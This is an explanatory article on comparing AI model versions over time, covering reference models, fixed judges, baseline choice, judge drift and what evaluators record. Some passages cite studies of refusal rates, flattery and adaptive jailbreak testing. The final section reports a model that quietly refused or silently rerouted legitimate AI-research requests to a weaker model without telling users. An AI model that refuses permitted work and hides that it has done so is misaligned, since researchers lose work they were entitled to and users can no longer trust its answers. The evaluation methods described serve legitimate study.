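# Frozen reference models and fixed judges for comparing AI models over time

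## What a comparison over time has to hold fixed

Companies that serve AI models to the public replace them every few months. A newer version may refuse more requests, flatter its users more, or admit ignorance less often. People inside and outside these companies check for such changes by putting the same questions to both versions and having another AI model, a classifier (a program that sorts answers into categories), or a group of people score the answers. But the questions, the scoring, and the older version can also change, so a difference in scores does not necessarily reflect a difference between the models.

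### The ChatGPT study of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The older versions could still be tested because OpenAI offered all four through its API, which lets other programs send requests to a model. The study's best-known test used 500 questions about whether a given number, such as 17077, is prime, with an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's answers also shrank from an average of 821 characters to about four, because the June version skipped the steps and answered only "No".

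Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in this test were prime, so the correct answer was always "yes". When they tried the models on 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always called those prime too, while the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse pattern. On Narayanan and Kapoor's reading, all four models were guessing about equally badly, and a change in the guess explained the result that many readers had taken as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

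A little arithmetic shows how much the choice of numbers matters. Suppose a model answers "prime" with probability *p* whatever the number is, and a share *s* of the test numbers really are prime. Its expected accuracy is then

*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*).

If every number is prime, *s* is 1 and the accuracy is *p*, so the test measures only the model's habit. If half the numbers are prime, the accuracy is 50% for every value of *p*. A change of habit alone could therefore lower accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4% on the first kind of test and leave it unchanged on the second.

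Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability, which a model acquires in its long and expensive first training, from behaviour, which cheaper and more frequent later training can change. A model may have a capability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. They found no evidence in the study that capability had been lost, but clear evidence that behaviour had changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection seems right about the headline figures, but it does not settle whether the March GPT-4 could tell primes from composites. In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues reported that the model correctly rejected composites divisible by 2 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with any factor below 30 to block such shortcuts, so the answer depends on which composites are tested.

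The revision also added a task without a yes-or-no answer, which was to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits ends at 1. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in the March version to 35.2% in the June version, but without that request it rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. The direction of the change therefore depended on one instruction in the prompt. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well, since the June version had largely stopped following the instruction that made the March version accurate.

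Two other parts of the study are closer to testing values than ability. Chen and colleagues wrote 100 sensitive requests that a model ought not to answer directly, and labelled the responses by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of them directly in its March version and 5% in its June version. They also gave the models 1,506 questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, and the June version often replied that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly everything, but 27% of its opinions changed between versions. To check how much of that was chance, the researchers ran each version twice. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. These results are more reliable than the prime-number result because they concern willingness to answer, which a hidden answer key can't distort, although different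 wording might still have given different rates.

### The parts of a score

Every number in that study depends on the model, the test prompts, whoever or whatever did the scoring, the baseline (the earlier result used for comparison), and the software that served the model. Any one of these can change while the others stay the same.

The comparison is meant to measure the model. The model changes when the provider trains it further or serves a different model under the same name.

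The test prompts change when someone adds, drops or rewords questions between rounds. Even unchanged prompts can stop working. If the questions and good answers to them get into a newer model's training data, that model may have learned the approved replies, so a set of questions about honesty would measure memory instead. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor listed this contamination among the hard problems of evaluating language models, along with sensitivity to the wording of prompts. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid contamination in their programming test by using only the 50 newest easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site.

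That programming test shows what the scoring can do. The website's automatic checker accepted 52% of the March GPT-4's programs and 10% of the June version's. The June version had taken to putting formatting marks around its code, which made the checker reject it. Once the researchers stripped out everything that was not code, the June figure became 70%. Same answers, two scoring rules, and the change over three months goes from a steep fall to a clear rise. (Ignoring an instruction to output only code is still a change in behaviour, as Chen and colleagues point out, but it is a different one from writing worse code.)

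When an AI model does the scoring, more can change. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that replacing the scoring model can change a score even when the answers stay the same. The way the answers are presented also matters. One scoring model they tested changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two answers. The program that reads the verdict from the scoring model's reply can affect the score too. In one of their experiments, this program recorded a win for answer A whenever it could not make out a first-round verdict, so A would appear to improve if such failures became more common. Human scorers have no version number, and they can raise their standards as they get used to better models.

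Whether a result is a rise or a fall depends on the baseline. The June GPT-4 answered 5% of the sensitive requests directly, far less than the March GPT-4 (21%) but slightly more than the March GPT-3.5 (2%). A baseline can also become unavailable. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down both GPT-3.5 versions on 13 September 2024 and the March GPT-4 on 26 March 2026, and it scheduled the June GPT-4 for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Others can still rescore the answers that Chen and colleagues published, but they can no longer ask the March GPT-4 new questions through OpenAI's ordinary service.

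The serving software is the easiest part to overlook. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, note that a provider can serve a fixed version of a model with a different system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), different decoding settings (which affect how much randomness goes into word choice) or a different limit on answer length. None of these changes alters the model itself, but a new line in the system prompt discouraging compliments, for example, could make it seem less prone to flattery.

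If two parts of the comparison change between measurements, the score alone does not show which one caused the difference. Separating the effect of a changed judge from that of a changed model requires a further calculation.

### Terms

Some papers call the older model an anchor, and others call it a baseline model. In the table, each term has one meaning.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
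| Reference model | An earlier model version that someone keeps unchanged in order to compare later versions with it | A team keeps last year's assistant to see whether this year's refuses more |
| Baseline | Whatever one compares a new result with: a reference model, its stored answers or its earlier score | Last year 12% of answers flattered the user, and this year's figure stands beside that one |
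| Judge | A model or classifier that scores answers | A model labels each answer honest or misleading |
| Fixed judge | A judge whose version, instructions and settings do not change | The same honesty labeller, with the same instructions, scores answers in both years |
| Rater | A human who scores answers | A person reads refusals and marks the needless ones |
| Snapshot | A dated model name that is meant to stay fixed | Refusal rates for gpt-4-0613 in two different months should describe one model |
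| Alias | A name that the provider may point at a newer model | Refusals rise under the name "gpt-4" because the name now leads to another model |
| Anchor set | A fixed collection of answers with human labels, which the judge rescores at intervals so that one can see whether it has changed | The judge rescores 200 answers that people have labelled flattering or not |
| Judge drift | A change over time in how a judge scores the same answers | The judge passes a compliment one year and marks it as flattery the next |
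| Rater drift | A change over time in how human raters score the same answers | Raters come to regard a vague answer as dishonest when they once let it pass |
| Absolute verdict | A verdict on whether an answer is acceptable, or how good it is | "This refusal is unreasonable" |
| Comparative verdict | A verdict on which of two answers is better | "Answer A is more honest than answer B" |
| Overlap run | A period in which one runs both the old and the new reference model, or both the old and the new judge, on the same material | For a month, two judges score the same refusals |
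| Retired model | A model that its provider no longer serves, whether or not anyone has kept the weights | Users can no longer ask the old assistant whether it would lie |
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up a model; with them and the right software one can run it again | A laboratory that has the old weights can still test the old model for flattery |

"Reference model" has a separate meaning in work on training, where it refers to the frozen copy used to keep a model from changing too much as it learns.

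A model's name is a poor guide to whether it is a snapshot or an alias. OpenAI's "gpt-4" was an alias for the snapshot gpt-4-0613. Anthropic's undated Claude names were also aliases at first. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Since the 4.6 generation, however, Anthropic's undated names are fixed, and an updated model gets a new name. Because names are unreliable in this way, Chen, Zheng and Zhu had to sort 129 models by hand, and they set aside 23 whose names could point to a changing model.

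Providers use their own terms for retirement. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" when it still works but has an announced end date, and "shutdown" when it no longer accepts requests through the standard API. In the table, "retired" refers only to shutdown models.

### Why the two kinds of verdict need different things fixed

Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, call it a tie, or reject both as bad. They describe a vote using the quality of each answer as the voter perceives it, *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub>, and a threshold *r* that an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. The voter rejects both answers when both *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> are below *r*. Otherwise the voter prefers the answer with the higher perceived quality.

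For example, a rater might score two replies for honesty out of ten, giving A a 6 and B a 5, and accept any score of 4 or more. Both replies pass. A year later, the same rater has become stricter and accepts nothing below 7. Both replies now fail, although neither has changed and A still ranks above B.

So an absolute verdict depends on a standard that the rater or judge carries from one occasion to the next, and a series of such verdicts is meaningful only if that standard stays the same. A comparative verdict depends on the difference between two answers seen together. It can remain valid when the standard changes, but only if the other answer stays the same. If a more honest model replaces B and scores 8, A loses, again without having changed.

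The comparison gives only limited protection. It depends on what the judge means by "better", and a judge that came to favour longer answers would reverse some verdicts between unchanged answers. Where voters may reject both answers, as on Chatbot Arena, Chen, Zheng and Zhu note that a higher threshold also changes which pairs still end in a choice, and this could shift the stronger model's share of wins. A comparative verdict also doesn't show how good either model is in absolute terms, since one of two models that both flatter their users badly will still come out ahead. Finally, the Arena votes concern the general quality of answers, so applying the reasoning to honesty or flattery is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

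### The order of the work

To compare models over time, an evaluator first chooses an earlier version as the reference. The evaluator then freezes that version and the judge, checks that both have stayed the same, and scores new models against the reference by preference. The provider will eventually withdraw the reference model, and keeping the series going after that depends partly on what developers have promised about preserving old models. When a score moves, the evaluator has to work out whether the model or the judge has changed. The judge will also need replacing at some point, perhaps because the models have become too capable for it to judge well, and human raters need to stay comparable over the same years. Someone checking a published comparison has to examine the same things and then decide how much a fixed baseline can establish.

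## Choosing which earlier version to compare against

An evaluator testing a new model can usually compare it with several earlier versions, and the choice can determine whether the model appears to have changed. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had five successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus review the same sample of scientific papers, with 22 to 24 papers for each version. From oldest to newest, the versions rated 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12% of the papers as worth accepting. The newest version's rate was 5 percentage points lower than that of the version just before it, a difference of about one paper in a sample this small, but 70 points lower than that of the first. These figures measure strictness in judging papers, not honesty or flattery, but the same arithmetic applies to any rate.

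### Five candidates

| Baseline | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The immediately preceding version | What will be different when the new version replaces the current one? | Slow movement spread over several releases |
| The first version in the series | How far has the model moved since the series began? | Movement that has since reversed |
| The last version with a full safety assessment | Does the old assessment still describe the model? | Changes in anything the assessors did not examine |
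| An outside open-weight model | Has the measurement itself shifted? | A shift that affects only the tested model's answers |
| A written standard or a human baseline | Is the behaviour acceptable, or close to what people do? | Movement from one side of the standard to the other |

The preceding version is a suitable baseline for anyone deciding whether to release or adopt the next one. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared two generations of commercial models this way, using 726 fixed prompts written to draw out harmful answers and over 82,000 human ratings. The prompts succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models than against their predecessors, and slightly less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. The Claude models were still the safest in the study, largely because they refused so often. Comparing a model with its predecessor shows which way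 it has changed, but evaluators need other evidence to judge how safe it is.

The last fully assessed version matters because safety assessments go out of date without any visible sign. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), on fairness audits of models bought as a service, notes that when the provider changes the model, nothing in the audit result shows that it has expired. Anyone relying on the audit therefore has to compare the current model with the one the auditors tested, even if there have been many releases in between.

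The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies subject to the EU's AI Act, lets a developer skip or reduce some of the work on a new model if that model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". To qualify as the reference, a model must either have passed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Chapter was published. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

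On a natural reading, a model that skipped parts of the assessment cannot then serve as the reference for its own successor, so a developer cannot extend the exemption through a long series of models that each differ slightly from the last. That seems a good design. It is weaker in two respects: a model already on the market may qualify as a reference without ever having had the full assessment, and the rule requires scores only for capabilities. For tendencies such as deception or discrimination, it requires only that there be no known differences likely to raise the risk materially, and a slow change in values that nobody had measured would seem to meet that requirement.

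An outside open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and keep, is used instead to detect changes in the measurement. As long as the evaluator runs the same weights with the same software and settings, the model's behaviour stays the same, so a lasting change in its score suggests that the measurement has shifted. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found such a shift in Chatbot Arena votes on 18 models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, at an average of 1.40 points a month. Someone watching only one of those 17 would have concluded that it was getting worse. When the researchers subtracted each month's shift, as estimated from other unchanged models, the average trend fell to 0.19 points a month.

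Those votes concern general quality, and the subtraction removes only score changes that the models share. If a judge becomes stricter about a style of flattery that only the tested model uses, the outside model's score will not change, so the subtraction will not correct for the judge's new strictness.

A human baseline can show whether a model is moving towards people or away from them. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' moral judgments with the average answers of a nationally representative sample of US adults, and found that every major provider's more capable models deviated further from that average. Comparing the versions only with each other would not have revealed this. The paper describes its results as preliminary because the sample of questions and answers was small.

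A fixed standard can also show that a problem remains even after models improve. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) covers four models behind ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. The newer models appeared less left-leaning than the older ones but still showed political bias.

Evaluators should record whether a model is above or below the standard, as well as its distance from it. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews of Guo's papers. The first Opus version was 51 points above that figure and the newest is 19 points below it. Someone who recorded only the distance would report that the model had moved 32 points closer to human judgment, when it had moved 70 points, from more lenient than the human reviewers to stricter.

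### Small steps and round trips

Suppose an evaluator asks every new version the same questions and records how often it gives an answer relevant to its values, such as agreeing with a user's false claim. The evaluator raises an alarm when the rate differs from the baseline by 3 percentage points or more. Here are two invented series of five versions each, with the alarms marked.

| Version | Series A | Change from preceding | Change from first | Series B | Change from preceding | Change from first |
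|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | | | 50% | | |
| 2 | 52% | +2 | +2 | 52% | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | 54% | +2 | +4 (alarm) | 48% | −4 (alarm) | −2 |
| 4 | 56% | +2 | +6 (alarm) | 52% | +4 (alarm) | +2 |
| 5 | 58% | +2 | +8 (alarm) | 50% | −2 | 0 |

In series A, the rate rises by 8 points. Comparing each version with the preceding one never triggers the alarm, but comparing each with the first version triggers it at version 3. In series B, the rate fluctuates and then returns to where it started. Comparison with the first version flags no change at any release, while comparison with the preceding version flags two, both of them real changes for a user accustomed to the previous version.

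More generally, if an alarm goes off when a model moves *a* points from the preceding version, the model can move just under (*n* − 1) × *a* points over *n* versions without triggering it. Anthropic released the five Opus versions in Guo's study between February and September 2026. A 3-point alarm on each of the four steps would have allowed almost 12 points of movement in about seven months. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because each release passes the check.

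A larger temporary shift than the one in series B, say from 50% to 58% and back, would also set off the first-version alarm, but only if somebody ran the comparison while the middle version was current. A later report comparing only the newest version with the first would show no change, even though people had used the middle version.

These examples treat every rate as exact, which real rates are not. For a rate near 50%, with *n* independent answers from each version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is √(0.5 / *n*). With 200 answers from each, that comes to 5 points, and a 3-point alarm would go off more often than not for a model that had not changed at all. For 3 points to equal two standard errors, the evaluator needs about 2,200 answers from each version. (Putting the same questions to both versions usually lowers this number somewhat.)

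One can also measure the noise directly by sampling one unchanged model twice and comparing the two samples as though they came from different models, as Kaplan (2026) does in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The difference should be about zero, so its distance from zero shows how large a shift chance alone can produce. When a comparison finds no change, the method also requires reporting how large a change it could have missed. In experiments that asked two small open-weight models about matters such as accepting human oversight, most of the noise came from the models' own variability rather than from the AI judge, so more questions would have helped more than a better judge.

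In series A, comparing version 5 with version 1 is about as noisy as comparing it with version 4, but the change is easier to detect because it is 8 points instead of 2. The disadvantage of using the first version as the baseline is that an error in its score affects every later comparison. If bad luck puts that score at 48.5% when the true rate is 50%, every later change looks 1.5 points too high. When each version is compared with the one before it, an error in version 3's score affects only two comparisons, in opposite directions. So it is worth collecting many more answers from the first version than from the others while it is still available.

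### Price indices and fish stocks

Economists face a similar choice when they measure inflation. Cage et al., in *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, a study from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, explain the two main methods. A fixed-base index compares each period's prices with those of one base period. A chained index compares each period with the one before and multiplies the results. The fixed-base index does not drift, but people buy less and less of the basket of goods it tracks. The chained index keeps its basket up to date but may drift from the long-run change in prices.

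An example from the economist Gregory Kurtzon shows how a chained index can drift. Two goods have equal weight, and their prices swap between $1 and $2, so each period one price doubles and the other halves. The average of the two ratios is (2 + ½) / 2 = 1.25, which looks like 25% inflation. In the next period the prices swap back, and the index rises another 25%. After two periods the chained index is 56% higher, even though both prices are back where they started.

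The parallel with AI models is only partial, because differences in percentage points add up exactly. The four steps of 2 points in series A make 8. If the evaluator uses the same prompts and the same fixed judge for every version, adding up the differences between neighbouring versions gives the same result as a comparison with the first version. The only problem is that nobody adds them up. Chain drift in the economists' sense can occur when the comparisons use different prompts or different judges, which can happen after a provider withdraws the reference model.

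Fisheries science offers a closer example of losses that nobody added up. Pauly (1995), in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the stocks at the start of their own careers as normal. As stocks kept shrinking, each generation measured only the loss since its own starting point, so the total loss went largely unnoticed. Pauly wanted scientists to make more use of old anecdotes as evidence of earlier stocks. Evaluators of AI models are better placed because they can keep the first version's answers on file.

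### How far successive models move

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, measured how much scores shift from one release to the next. They tested three successive generations of four open-weight chat model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), for a total of twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights). The five question sets were TruthfulQA (common falsehoods), BBQ and CrowS-Pairs (social stereotypes), ToxiGen (recognizing hateful text) and XSTest (telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sound harmful). Each checkpoint answered the same 200 items from each set under three prompt wordings, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

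They defined drift as the later generation's score minus the earlier one's, in percentage points. The absolute drift averaged 8.00 points over all 40 steps between neighbouring generations.

Some of that drift would appear even if no model had changed, so Fan and colleagues estimated how much. For each combination of model line, collection and wording, they pooled the three generations' answers to get one rate of correct answers. They then simulated scores 5,000 times for three generations that shared this rate. The simulated drift averaged 2.22 points and exceeded 3.30 in only one of every thousand runs. The real models' drift was 3.6 times the simulated average.

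The result did not change much when the researchers left out one collection or one model line at a time, or counted unreadable answers as wrong. The average stayed between 6.36 and 9.43 points. It was 7.68 points for the steps in which the model's size had not changed. Newer versions were not reliably better, since the score fell in 47.5% of the steps.

Fan and colleagues compared only neighbouring checkpoints, but they print every checkpoint's scores, so readers can also calculate the change from the first generation to the third, which averages 10.8 points. Two steps of 8 points in the same direction would add up to 16, so a good deal of the movement cancels out. The two steps go in opposite directions in 11 of the 20 combinations of model line and question collection.

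In the same scores, the choice of baseline would change whether the third generation sets off an alarm in 8 of the 20 combinations. This assumes a 5-point alarm, since 3 points is too tight for this many answers. In 4 of the 8, the alarm goes off only against the second generation, and in the other 4 only against the first. Of the remaining 12 combinations, it goes off against both baselines in 8 and against neither in 4. With a 3-point alarm, the choice of baseline would change the result in 7 combinations.

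Qwen's scores give real examples of both kinds of disagreement. On BBQ, they rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0%. Each change was more than 20 points, but the last score is only 2.3 points above the first generation's. On ToxiGen, they fell from 71.3% to 66.0% and then to 61.7%. The second drop is too small to trigger the 5-point alarm, although the total drop is nearly 10 points.

These numbers may not apply to other models. None of the twelve checkpoints has more than 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers ran them all in a compressed form. Four of the five collections were altered from their standard versions, and two of those four used answer keys generated by a rule. The generations within a line differ in training data, training method and sometimes size, so the audit cannot show what caused a shift. The simulation treats answers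 as independent even though the same items recur throughout, which could make the no-drift figure too high or too low. The researchers kept only totals, so nobody can redo the comparison item by item.

It is also unclear how much of the drift concerns values. The tests are mostly multiple-choice, and a model can lose points on a truthfulness test by misreading the question or answering in an awkward format. The evidence seems ample for Fan and colleagues' modest conclusion that a trust score applies only to the checkpoint tested and that evaluators should measure again for every materially new release.

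### The case against the first version

The most obvious objection to using the first version is its age. It may be so much weaker than its successors that they win nearly every comparison, which tells us little. It may also be unable to do some things that matter now, such as working unsupervised for hours, so the series would leave those behaviours out. Economists face the same problem when the basket of goods in a price index becomes outdated. Cage et al. cite an argument by Forsyth and Fowler that, for one good index formula, the benefit of staying representative generally outweighs the small drift that comes with chaining.

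A more serious objection is that the first version may have been a bad model. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's rate of direct answers to sensitive requests fell by 16 points. That counts as drift from the earlier version, but most people would call it an improvement. A team that treats every departure from its first version as a fault will also flag its own repairs. And if the first version flattered half of its users and the newest one does the same, the comparison will show no change even though the problem remains. The comparison measures only how much the model has changed, so the team also needs a written standard or a human baseline to judge whether the change was good.

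Both objections are much weaker if the evaluator reports two baselines, the first version and the preceding one, instead of the first alone. Adding the second baseline takes little work. If the evaluator has kept the scores, and the prompts and judge have stayed the same, it requires only one more subtraction. Comparative verdicts take more work, because the judge must compare the new model's answers with those of each reference model.

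The two figures are also more useful together. A small latest step and a large total, as in the Opus series, mean most of the change happened in earlier releases, and anyone who set a rule under the first version should review it. In Guo, for example, a rule that flags every paper the AI reviewer would not accept would have flagged 4 of 22 papers under the first version and 21 of 24 under the newest. A large latest step and a small total mean the model has returned close to where it started, which may matter a great deal to people who adapted to the version in between. For absolute scores, there is little reason not to print the whole series, so readers can compare against any version they like.

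### Choosing before the results are in

Even an author who prints the whole series has to choose which comparison goes in the headline or sets off the alarm. The newest Opus version's acceptance rate is 5 points lower than the previous version's, 42 lower than the third version's, 34 lower than the second's and 70 lower than the first's. All four comparisons involve the same newest model and essentially the same papers. An author who picks the baseline after seeing these numbers is in effect picking the amount of drift, perhaps without meaning to. The same problem occurs outside AI. Cage et al. found that some of their measures of drift in the price index depended on which month they took as the base.

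A workable rule is to write down two baselines before running the new version and to report the results for both, whatever they show. One is the last version released before the new one. It should be a released version because a developer has many internal versions and could choose among them. The other is the earliest version with complete results under the current prompts and judge, which also leaves little room for discretion. If the purpose is to decide whether an old safety assessment still holds, the last fully assessed version should replace the earliest one.

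The same note should set an alarm threshold for change from each baseline, above the noise that an unchanged model produces. It should also list the events that would justify replacing the long-term baseline, such as the provider withdrawing that model. Otherwise a team can switch to a newer baseline whenever the cumulative change looks bad, and end up comparing only adjacent versions again.

Guo did something close to this for a second test. Before any model had reviewed the new papers, Guo specified in a time-stamped plan that the first and newest Opus versions would be compared, and that a fall of at least 25 points would count as confirming the drift. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share accepted fell from 62% to 10%, and no paper moved from rejection to acceptance. The plan rules out trying several pairs of versions on the new papers and keeping the most striking, but the choice of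 versions was still not neutral, because Guo already knew from the smaller sample that these two were far apart.

Sometimes a team finds a good reason to add another baseline late, such as learning that the first version ran with the wrong system prompt. It can then add the new comparison, disclose that it chose this baseline after seeing the results, and keep the two planned comparisons in the report.

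## Freezing the reference model and the judge, and checking that they stayed the same

Once an evaluator has chosen the baselines, the reference model and the judge have to stay the same until the series ends. A snapshot name does not specify everything that affects the answers and scores, and unrecorded details are hard to reconstruct a year later.

### What to store

| What to store | For which | What to record |
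|---|---|---|
| Model | Both | The weights and a checksum (a short code that changes if any file changes), or else the provider, the exact snapshot name and any version the server reports |
| System prompt and request | Both | The full text that reached the server, including any tool descriptions |
| Sampling settings | Both | Temperature, length limit and reasoning effort, including values left at their defaults |
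| Scoring instructions | Judge | The complete text, and the order in which the judge sees the answers |
| Answer parser | Both | The code that turns a reply into a score, and what it does with a reply it cannot read |
| Serving software | Both | Software version, hardware and numerical precision, or the platform and region of a hosted model |
| Date | Both | The date of each request |
| Raw outputs | Both | Every complete reply, including refusals, cut-off replies and repeat runs, with token counts |

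The text that reaches a model can differ a lot from the question an evaluator typed. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, intercepted what several command-line programs for developers send. By default, the Claude program added a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering and descriptions of 30 tools to each question. With every optional part switched off, it still added about 500 characters.

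Default settings need recording too. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its judge without setting a temperature, the main control on randomness, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on some borderline answers disagreed up to about half the time.

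The length limit and the parser can affect which verdicts are counted. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports that a pilot study lost about 24% of one judge's verdicts because some replies hit the length limit before reaching the verdict. Making the judge fill in a fixed form brought the losses close to zero. An evaluator who changed the length limit or the parser between rounds would be scoring a somewhat different set of answers each time.

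An edit to the scoring instructions can do more damage. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, ChatGPT scored the same eight stored answers from Gemini under three versions of the judge's setup. The average was 0.0 out of 10 under the first version, 8.0 under the second and 10.0 under the third. All eight answers failed a structure check under the first version and none failed it under the other two, so the zero probably reflects a formatting rule more than the answers' quality. Eight answers are too few to show how common such jumps are, but scores from these three versions don't belong in one series.

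Raw outputs are the most valuable item in the table because they let someone redo every later step. Huang's package contains the prompt, reply, refusal flag, date and token count for each of 1.35 million trials, along with code that recalculates every published estimate from the reply text. The token counts matter because reporting only the reasoning setting would have misdescribed the run. When Huang requested low reasoning effort from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model did no reasoning on 96.5% of calls.

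### What stored answers can replace

An evaluator who has saved the old answers can rescore them with a new judge, fix a parser error, or compare them with a new model's answers to the same questions. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts, compares each new model's answers with saved answers from gpt-4-0314, a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that has since been retired.

Stored answers can't show how the reference model would have responded to prompts it was never given. If users start to worry next year about flattery in medical advice, and the stored prompts cover only essays and business plans, the old model's behaviour on medical advice is unknown unless someone can still run it. One partial remedy is to give the reference model far more prompts than the current test needs while it is still available, and store the extra answers unread.

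Long conversations are harder to store. Suppose a test checks whether an assistant abandons a correct answer when the user keeps objecting. The second objection has to respond to the assistant's reply to the first, so each model ends up in a different conversation. An evaluator can script the user's side in advance, though this makes the conversation somewhat less realistic, and should then keep the whole exchange. When Ayyagari's judges scored second-turn answers without seeing the first turn, the scores varied about twice as much between runs as first-turn scores did.

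In adaptive tests, a person or program rewrites a request after each refusal until the model gives a harmful answer. The successful requests are fitted to the old model, so replaying them on a new one tends to make the new one look safer, because nobody has searched for its weak points. A fair comparison needs a fresh search against both models, so both have to be running.

A single stored answer per question also doesn't show how much the model's answers vary. When Huang sent GPT-5.6 Luna identical prompts again three to fourteen days later, at temperature 1, it gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time, but its average moral stance barely moved (+0.001). Someone comparing single answers might have mistaken this noise for drift. Storing several answers to each question, preferably from different days, helps avoid that mistake.

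### Different behaviour under the same name

Huang's main study covers 20 moral dilemmas and a known oddity in how models answer yes-or-no questions about them. Models often answer no both when asked whether they approve of an action and when asked separately whether they oppose it. The supplement bears directly on frozen reference models because it compares the same model over time. Huang ran matched prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 through the same program, whose added text had changed only in its date and version stamps.

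With reasoning switched off, the effect of the options' order in the prompt roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of swapping "approve" for "oppose" stayed at −0.273. Someone who tracked only the second measure would have reported that the model was stable. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care. When Huang requested low reasoning effort, the model reasoned in 59% of runs in June and none in August.

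According to Huang, Anthropic promises to keep a named model's weights and configuration fixed, but not the serving layer, which includes the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. Anthropic's documentation describes the resulting differences as minor. Huang concludes that behaviour drifted while the model's name stayed the same, but does not claim to know which mechanism caused this.

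Chance is the main alternative explanation for the halved order effect, because that figure rests on only 11 matched groups of prompts. Two larger comparisons found falls of 41% to 48%, which makes chance less likely. Huang also measured how much answers to repeated prompts vary when nothing is known to have changed. Agreement was 97.5% and 98.8%, but these figures are for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, not Sonnet 4.6. The loss of reasoning at low effort is stronger evidence, since a fall from 59% of runs to none is hard to attribute to chance. Huang advises anyone combining data from different dates to rerun some of the old prompts first and report the difference.

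A second case from 2026 looks more dramatic and is much weaker. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as a judge. Another model answered tasks using one of eleven prompting strategies, GPT-4o compared each answer with one written under a fixed strategy, and a program then raised the weight of strategies that won and lowered the weight of those that lost. Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on one kind of task, A, carried over to another, B, and measured this as

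*γ* = ‖*w*<sub>A→B</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>‖ / ‖*w*<sub>B</sub>‖,

where *w*<sub>B</sub> is the set of strategy weights after training on B alone and *w*<sub>A→B</sub> is the set after training on A and then B. In May, eight runs gave an average *γ* of 1.176, a strong carry-over. In June, the same protocol gave zero in all eight runs, and zero again in the opposite direction, from B to A. Liu writes that a silent update to the model is the only plausible explanation.

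Liu also reached GPT-4o through a third-party proxy, which could have failed or passed the requests to a different model. The zeros are suspicious because the program picks strategies at random, so two sets of trained weights would hardly ever match exactly, let alone in every run. They would match if the weights had never moved from their starting values, which would happen if no verdict had registered. Liu excluded another GPT-4o run, whose results were also zeros, as a data artifact.

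On 27 June, Liu tried the same snapshot name through a different service, and the strong effect returned, with an average *γ* of 1.254 over five runs. (Liu calls this a replication on the official API in one passage, but says in another that nobody attempted one.) If OpenAI had updated the model, it must have reversed the update within weeks or applied it on only one route. A fault in the earlier June batch seems at least as likely as a silent update. The judge's raw replies from that batch would probably show which explanation is right, because they would show whether GPT-4o had returned any usable verdicts.

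Sometimes a different model answers under the same name. In June 2026, researchers noticed that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 was refusing, or giving degraded answers to, some requests about AI research, such as training a competing model or debugging AI code. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, which draws on reporting by Wired, Fable 5 quietly rerouted such requests to a weaker model, and its documentation did not mention this. Anthropic apologized and said it would tell users when a request is refused or rerouted.

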